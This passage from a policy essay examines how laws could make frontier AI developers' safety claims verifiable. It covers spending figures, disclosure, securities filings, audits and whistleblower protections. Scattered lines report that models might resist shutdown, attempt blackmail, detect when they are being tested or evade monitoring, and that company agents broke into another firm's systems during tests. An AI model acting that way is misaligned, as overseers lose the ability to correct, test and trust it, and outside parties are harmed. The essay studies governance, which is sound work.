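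A required percentage for safety research is easy to state, and a company cannot meet it with a well-written document, but it can meet it by reclassifying other research as safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic has said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. If a law required 10% of research spending to go to safety, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, $600 million of it on safety, could comply by relabeling $400 million of its other research.

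| What the company does | Safety research | All research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $600 million | $10 billion | 6% |
| Pays for new safety work by cutting other research | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Relabels $400 million of product work as safety | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Moves $4 billion of research into "product development" | $600 million | $6 billion | 10% |
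| Relabels $200 million and moves $2 billion | $800 million | $8 billion | 10% |

Only the second row adds any safety research. A developer could relabel other work as safety research without lying, because training a chatbot to follow instructions or to stop inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. The total is just as flexible. A draft federal statute by Dean Ball counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. On one reading, a $4 billion computing contract would count in full if research used 51% of it and not at all if research used 49%.

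A statute could make the figure harder to manipulate by listing the activities that count, splitting spending that serves two purposes and requiring companies to publish the largest projects in each category. It should also specify whether the figure measures money or computing power, because safety teams may need more people and fewer chips than the teams training the next model. Even an accurate figure of 10% would not show that anyone listened to the researchers. Publishing the figure every year is more useful than setting a target, since a company would struggle to explain a fall from 6% to 2% under any definition.

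Charnock and colleagues focus more on how developers use their own models. Their proposal covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can also use them. It would have developers describe these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Some of the details would give a director or regulator a good idea of who is in charge. These include what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, whether agents work alone for minutes or for days, which uses are forbidden, and who has access.

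The need for disclosure is growing because a model can do much of its most consequential work before any customer sees it. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that if governments ever need to slow the automation of AI research, they would first have to define the point at which it becomes dangerous, which they could hardly do without knowing how far automation has gone.

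Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has risks. A developer that revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research might alarm its rivals into doing the same. Details of its monitoring could help attackers, or the models themselves, to evade it. They suggest giving broad summaries to the public and the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, which seems right for most of their questions.

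### What investors are entitled to know

A private company can raise billions of dollars from wealthy or professional investors without giving them any particular document. Large investors negotiate contracts that entitle them to financial reports and other information. A company that issues its employees more than $10 million of securities in a year under the usual exemption must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. Otherwise, the main federal limit on what a private company tells its investors is the ban on fraud.

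A company that goes public has to file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, that describes the material risks of buying its shares. After listing, it must file regular reports and disclose certain events quickly. For example, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days after deciding that the incident is material.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Both tests concern the investor's decision about the shares.

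In the pathogen example, the company's expected loss from a release was $50 million, which is 0.005% of its value if it is worth $1 trillion. Even the full $5 billion it would pay after a disaster would be 0.5%. Accountants often presume that anything under 5% of the relevant figure is immaterial, although the SEC's staff warn against relying on that alone. The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it did not need to tell investors about this test, even though most of the harm would fall on people who might not own its shares.

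The most extreme risk, that AI kills everyone, does not affect investment decisions because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and made its filing public on October 26. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

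Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models might resist being shut down or try something like blackmail, and that as AI does more of the work of building AI, flaws could pass from one model to the next and would be hard to detect (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It might discover some capabilities only after release (The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). Models may also know when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can assess their safety, according to a draft seen by Reuters in September.

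These admissions are serious, and some go beyond what SB 53 requires. But they follow the logic of securities law. The passages quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* repeatedly end with the warning that an accident "could adversely affect our business". The September draft gave no figure for safety spending. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone besides investors.

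The length of the list is weak evidence of candour, because companies have a legal reason to list everything. Unnecessary warnings rarely lead to lawsuits, but an investor who buys in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The directors are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

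Fraud law is more useful against companies that exaggerate their safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although it knew that one of the plane's flight-control systems needed fixing. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million to settle the SEC's charges that they had misled investors. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

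An AI developer that told investors it tested every model for pathogen risks, when it had skipped one, could face a similar case. So could a developer that warned its agents "might" break into other companies' systems when they already had. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue over risk warnings that omitted a privacy flaw Google had already found. A claim such as "safety is our highest priority" is usually too vague to support a lawsuit. Private investors suing for fraud must also show that the false statement was deliberate or reckless and cost them money, so they would have no case over a false safety claim that hurt only the public.

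### Whether developers do what they publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made promises to the Biden administration on matters such as security and testing. It turned the promises into a rubric and scored each company on public evidence that it had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

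Those figures measure publicly visible compliance. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, so the study cannot show how many promises were broken. It does show that outsiders often could not tell whether a promise had been kept, which is an argument for mandatory disclosure.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could comply fully with one of the lowest-scoring frameworks and still do very little to manage risk.

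Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its safety report several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul, and Google said it was honouring its commitments. SB 53 now requires a report by the time a developer deploys a model, which covers most early releases. But it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could try to describe a public preview that way.

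In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

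That dispute shows a problem with making companies obey their own frameworks. A precise promise is easier to break, so a careful lawyer will advise the company to make vaguer ones. New York counters this by requiring detail. A legislature could go further and require every framework to state who decides on a release, what result would stop it and who can make an exception.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including by making companies publish information. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility. Under this test, the government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about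 the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law about pregnancy centres, most of which opposed abortion. The law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court said the notice did not concern the centres' own services and that abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to say in their advertising that they had no medical licence. This was a fact about the centres themselves, but the Court found the requirement too burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

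Even an accurate disclosure can convey a contested message. Under a 2010 law, the SEC required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court struck down the requirement to make that statement in 2014, and again after a rehearing in 2015, because it made companies tell customers that their goods were "ethically tainted". The court left in place the duties to investigate and file a report.

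*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is probably the most dangerous precedent for a California AI law, because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers the state. The case concerned a state law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to give opinions on divisive political questions, so it applied the strictest constitutional test and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. The state later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

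A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Having developers send safety reports confidentially to a regulator therefore does not remove the constitutional problem.

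AI developers can argue that SB 53 also makes them express opinions about a disputed danger, because a company whose leaders think catastrophic AI is science fiction must still publish its approach to catastrophic risk. The state can respond with good reason that whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a question about what a product does, much like whether a drug damages the liver. Laboratory tests can help answer such questions, but they can't determine whether something is hate speech. SB 53 also lets each company set its own thresholds and reach its own conclusions.

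In December 2025 xAI brought the first case about AI disclosure, challenging AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI claimed that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with the state and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling was preliminary and concerned data, and a higher court might treat risk assessments differently.

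A drafter can lower the risk by asking for facts. A requirement to report that "the model answered 41 of 50 test questions correctly, and trained biologists averaged 30" is much easier to defend than a requirement to state that the model is dangerous. Requiring companies to disclose the date on which the board saw the result and how it voted is also much easier to defend. Chakravorti's second prospectus would be harder to defend if it required companies to estimate the harm they might do to society. The drafter could put any such estimate in a severable clause and let companies publish their disagreement beside it.

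### Trade secrets and security

Disclosure can also destroy a trade secret, which the law treats as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a federal law that let officials release its health and safety data. The Supreme Court held that releasing the data could be a taking of property if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted it, but not if the company had known the disclosure conditions and still submitted the data to get permission to sell its product. An AI statute should therefore specify from the start which information officials may publish.

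A state still cannot make developers disclose everything. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because the recipes were valuable and the state had not shown that publishing them would do much to protect health. A law that made developers publish their training methods would face the same objection. Test scores and the names of the people who approve releases reveal much less about how to build a rival model.

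Security is the stronger reason for secrecy in the pathogen example. An attacker might learn from a full report which questions the model answers best and which safeguard fails. The developer could still publish the score, the kind of test and the decision, and give the full report to the regulator and the board.

Developers can also use these exceptions to hide embarrassing results. California and New York require developers to describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires developers to send the state an unredacted copy automatically. A better rule would require them to send one on the day they publish the report, so that officials could check whether a redaction removed dangerous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, or only a bad result.

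## Requiring internal controls, internal audit and outside auditors

Even an unredacted safety report is only the company's own account. A developer could write that it tests every model for pathogen risks before staff use it, and an official reading the report would not know if engineers had skipped the test twice. Someone would have to check the company's controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent or catch particular mistakes. A statute can require the company to employ internal auditors to do this and to give outside auditors access.

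### Following one control through the company

For example, a rule might bar a company from running a model internally until the model has been tested for dangerous capabilities. The testing team applies the rule first. It asks each new model questions about pathogens, records the score and unlocks the model for other staff. The team may not notice that its test is weak, because the same people write the questions and judge the answers. It may also give in when a research group says it needs the model that night.

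A risk function, a unit under an executive who does not run research, monitors whether the testing team follows the rule. Each week it might compare the list of models running on the company's computers with the list of completed tests. This would expose a model that had never been tested, but would probably miss one that researchers had heavily retrained and kept under its old name, because that name would appear on both lists.

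Internal auditors check the control later and should not rely on either list. They could sample the raw computing records, check when each model first ran and when its test finished, and ask who approved any exceptions. If the company started 400 model versions in a year and eight ran before their tests, a random sample of 25 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the eight, and a sample of 100 about a 90% chance. Since this control leaves time stamps, the auditors would do better to have a computer compare them for all 400 versions.

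The head of internal audit then reports to the board safety committee. The directors can order managers to fix the fault and ask why it happened, but they may hear about it months after the models ran. They may also be reassured by a report that 98% of models were tested on time, even though one of the eight that were not was the most dangerous model of the year.

Finally, an outside auditor repeats some of this work and judges whether internal audit is competent and free to report bad news. Outsiders have less to fear from the chief executive, but they know the systems less well, visit perhaps once a year and see mainly what the company shows them. If they only have to confirm that the company followed its procedure, they will approve a company whose pathogen test is useless, as long as it ran the test on every model.

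The EU's Code of Practice divides these jobs among different people. A signatory can comply by making the executives who run research and products responsible for managing severe risks, and assigning the monitoring of those risks to an executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the process works, with support from an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, from outsiders. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An American statute could copy almost word for word the separation between running research and monitoring its risks.

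### What internal audit would do at an AI developer

The code leaves companies to design the audit function themselves. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They observe that developers already pay outsiders to test particular model capabilities and certify their information security, but find little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its safety framework.

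They describe audits at three levels. In the pathogen example, an audit of the model would check whether the test measures what the model can really do. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the company's computers block an untested model. A governance audit would establish who can grant an exception and whether that person had seen the test results.

Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can miss what a company does in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017. Hackers still broke in through known software weaknesses that the company had failed to patch.

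The head of internal audit would report directly to the board, which would approve a yearly audit plan. An in-house team knows the systems and keeps dangerous information inside the company, though outsiders may see its work as "marking one's own homework". If the company recruits auditors from its safety teams without a waiting period, they can also end up auditing controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to the same information. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head who brings in outside specialists. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024, so a young developer could also start with an outside firm.

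Timing is harder, because companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, while major AI models come out about every 110 days. A fault in the pathogen test could therefore affect three releases before the auditors returned. Auditing everything every quarter would take testers away from testing, but auditors could add quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident, or use software to check some controls continuously.

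The paper is a design study, so it cannot show that internal audit has made any AI developer safer. It also acknowledges that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders. A reporting line to the board will not help much if the chief executive can cut the auditors' budget or dismiss the head of internal audit. A statute should require the board safety committee's consent for either step, and give the auditors a right to see any record and question any employee.

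### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Besides requiring independent audit committees, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies, under Section 404, to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work and to publish their conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

A typical control requires two people to approve any payment above $1 million. Managers document and test the control, and the auditor then checks who approved a sample of payments. If either finds a "material weakness", a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts won't be caught in time, the company must disclose it. Section 404 imposes no fine for a weakness, but investors and lenders will read about it, so managers have a reason to fix it before the end of the year.

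A safety statute could define a material weakness as a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility that a dangerous model will run or reach customers without the required test. The company in the example would have to disclose that eight models had run early, even if all eight proved harmless. The public would learn more from that disclosure than from a general description of the company's procedures.

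Section 404 has been expensive, especially for small companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006) that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rule first applied, and found that the rule roughly doubled audit fees and lowered the market value of small companies. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the requirement for an outside auditor's opinion.

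The costs should be less of a concern when a law covers only frontier developers. At 13 cents per $100 of revenue, a company with $500 million would pay $650,000 a year. A safety audit might cost several times as much because few people can do one, but the company could still afford it.

The evidence on quality is mixed but mostly favourable. Iliev found that companies subject to the rule reported their earnings more conservatively. In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (2008), Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues found that companies with weak controls had less reliable accounting estimates, and that the estimates improved once auditors confirmed that the company had fixed the weakness. But in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Rice and Weber found that, of the companies that later had to correct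 their accounts because of weak controls, only about a third had disclosed the weakness at the time.

Financial auditors also had a much easier task than AI safety auditors do. Accountants have agreed for decades on how to record a sale or a debt, and an auditor can ask a bank whether the cash exists. Safety researchers have no comparable agreement on what score on a pathogen test makes a model too dangerous, or on how hard a tester must try to get a dangerous answer from it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

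Standards for auditing controls were less settled in 2002 than standards for auditing accounts, and they developed partly through use. Auditors tested far too much in the first years, and in 2007 regulators told them to concentrate on the biggest risks. The SEC's *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (2009) found that the average yearly cost of compliance then fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. A legislature could likewise start before safety standards are perfect, with facts that an auditor can check today, such as whether the developer tested a model before using it.

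### Outside audits in state laws and federal bills

California and New York rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. Illinois is the first state to also require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other disclosure duties. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have enough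 power.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants wrote such standards for financial statements, so the first safety auditors will have to work out for themselves what many of the terms mean for a pathogen test.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. If the developer has broken its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A bad audit does not by itself stop a release. According to The X Radio, legislators delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028, and their amendments on auditors' qualifications and confidential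 information responded to concerns from Anthropic and others.

California has started by regulating auditors, without requiring anyone to hire one. The governor signed two bills on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about a developer.

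The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official digest of the final law mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join a developer's staff soon after approving its controls. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

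The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require an independent organisation to determine whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports this requirement but has not endorsed the rest of the bill.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. CNA reports that developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed disaster, such as a biological attack, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Only the department could then ask a judge to halt the model. An evaluator who found only that a developer had skipped tests on half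 its models would not have to make the 72-hour report. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Measure | Who audits and who pays | What the auditor checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | An auditor the developer picks and pays | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and the strength of its controls | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
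| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted | An auditor the developer picks and pays, if it wants one | Controls needed to comply with state law, and a model's risks | Nothing automatic for the developer; a bad auditor can lose its status |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced | An independent organisation | Whether safety protocols keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The US Attorney General can sue developers that violate the Act |
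| Anthropic's draft, not introduced | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The developer and its models | A judge can halt a model that poses an imminent risk |

ARI distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. An auditor in Illinois does the first, and would have to approve a developer whose framework openly allowed a 1% chance of a pandemic. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether 1% was acceptable. ARI would never delegate that decision to a private firm, because it amounts to setting public policy. ARI's position seems right, at least until a public body has said how much risk is too much.

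### How outside audits fail

The most obvious danger is that auditors will be lenient to avoid losing a client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though the roughly $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. A safety auditor would have only five to ten possible clients in the United States. If it had five clients paying equal fees, offending one would put a fifth of its income at risk.

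The rules for listed companies give the choice of auditor to a board committee, but SB 315 does not. After Enron, Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A consulting contract might count as a forbidden financial interest under SB 315, but the Act does not define "financial interest".

An experiment in India suggests that a legislature should go further. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory usually chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people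 repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of a model. Still, Illinois could collect the fees from developers and assign the auditors itself at little extra cost, because the Act already makes developers pay for its administration.

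The main obstacle is the shortage of auditors to assign. ARI sees no healthy market for them yet, and would have federal examiners do all the work at first. They would include a permanent team like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks. Private auditors would join as they became available. In the last phase, the developer would pick one auditor for each area of risk and the government would assign another, and officials would settle any disagreement between the two.

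Even independent auditors can examine the wrong evidence. Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion was supposed to be in bank accounts, but the Financial Times reported in 2020 that the company's auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from others instead of asking the bank. AI auditors could make the same mistake if they read a developer's safety framework and meeting minutes but don't examine its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mostly on Anthropic's answers about a list of assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence itself.

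SB 315 gives auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, but does not expressly let them run the model. The developer may also forbid them to take notes or make copies, and require them to read everything on its premises. Some of these limits make sense because test questions about pathogens have to stay secret, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare this year's test with last year's. ARI wants auditors to test models as well as inspect practices. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and nobody responded, and auditors can discover through inspection that the test was never run. A statute could let auditors repeat a sample of tests on the developer's own computers and keep their notes in a safe there.

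Auditors may also rely too heavily on checklists, because a completed checklist protects them if something goes wrong later. A developer could satisfy every item on a 60-item list except the pathogen test. That failure would be harder to hide if auditors had to name the most serious fault they found, however good the overall result. A public body should also redo some audits without warning. Sarbanes-Oxley created a public body to inspect financial auditors, and the repeated measurements in Gujarat served the same purpose. California's law lets the state investigate auditors but depends partly on reports of misconduct from members of the public, who will rarely see an audit from the inside.

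### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

A legislature could reward developers that volunteer for audits instead of making audits compulsory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by customers who misused its models could not sue it for damages in tort.

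Ball thinks an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards, under government supervision. They would oversee the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, so a developer could not avoid oversight by changing what it called a model.

The protection would apply in the pathogen example, because a novice who used the model to make a pathogen would be a customer misusing it. On the figures used earlier, a board that counted only the company's costs would wait if the chance of disaster were above 6%. With certification, the company would no longer face the $5 billion loss, so waiting would not be cheaper for it at any level of risk. The public would be better off than under the present law if the certifier insisted on the fix, but if it approved the model without the fix, victims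 would not recover even the $5 billion.

Certifiers would also compete for the same few clients. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer would get the same protection from a lenient certifier as from a strict one. The protection would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own tests and no customer was involved.

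California considered a similar bargain and dropped it. In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury described certification under SB 813 as giving developers "a powerful affirmative defense" against some lawsuits. One version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A careful developer can therefore use a good audit in its defence, and the victim's lawyers can ask what the auditor examined and how the company dealt with any faults the auditor found.

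## Enforcing the law: whistleblowers, penalties and personal liability

An outside auditor may visit only once a year, so an employee will usually be the first to notice that a developer has broken the law. Suppose a developer's published framework forbids releasing a model that gives novices real help with pathogens until engineers have fixed the problem. The chief executive releases the model without the fix, and the company's public report states that it followed the framework. One of the testers knows the report is false. The company will face a penalty only if she reports the violation and an official with the power to sue takes the case.

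### What the tester may report

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) protects a "covered employee" of an AI developer fairly well. The developer may not punish her for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or her own managers that it has broken the law. She may also report a lawful activity if she has reasonable cause to think it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order the company to reinstate her while the case continues, and must consider whether the firing might deter her colleagues from speaking up.

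SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the company's computers and happens to see the test results probably isn't one of them. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting that the company had violated SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credits the law with giving staff a secure channel for concerns and making companies tell them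 their rights.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed 500 teenagers one at a time would not count. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have protected complaints like hers unless they also concerned a violation of the Act.

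The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* copies much of California's text and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of places to report. It omits California's rules on burden of proof, lawyers' fees and temporary reinstatement. It also creates no private right of action, so a fired tester would probably have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). However, the state's labour law already protects any employee, former employee or contractor who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. An engineer who reports such a danger may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

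### What the federal bill would add

In May 2025 three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies in every state, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would be protected when reporting a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, and the bill sets no minimum number of victims. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

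A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days, according to Congress Docket's *S. 1792*. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay, damages and lawyers' fees. The bill would not protect reports the worker knew were false.

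AI companies pay their staff largely in stock, so double back pay could fall short of a worker's loss if a court counted only salary. Suppose the tester earned $300,000 in salary and $1.2 million in stock a year, and spent a year out of work. Double back pay on her salary alone would be $600,000, against a loss of $1.5 million. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, asks Congress to include equity expressly. It also notes that the company would compensate the worker but pay no penalty for the retaliation itself, and proposes a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

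### Contracts that keep staff quiet

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not illegal.

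Equity gives a private company power over employees long after they leave. They often cannot sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale, so the company can punish critics by excluding them from the next sale, even if it never cancels their stock.

SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the federal bill would override confidentiality agreements and forced arbitration. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025), who is one of the bill's sponsors, says restrictive severance agreements have discouraged reports to the government. Both measures protect only reports made inside the company or to officials, so neither would cover the kind of public warning Kokotajlo wanted to give. A contract could therefore allow the tester to call the attorney general but forbid her to speak to a newspaper.

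Caution is reasonable because a leaked pathogen report might help an attacker. As a compromise, European Union law lets a worker go public if she has told the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may also go public at once if the danger is imminent. An American statute could copy these rules, keep the ban on publishing dangerous technical details, and forbid companies to cancel equity or exclude anyone from share sales because of a lawful statement about safety.

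### Whether to pay for tips

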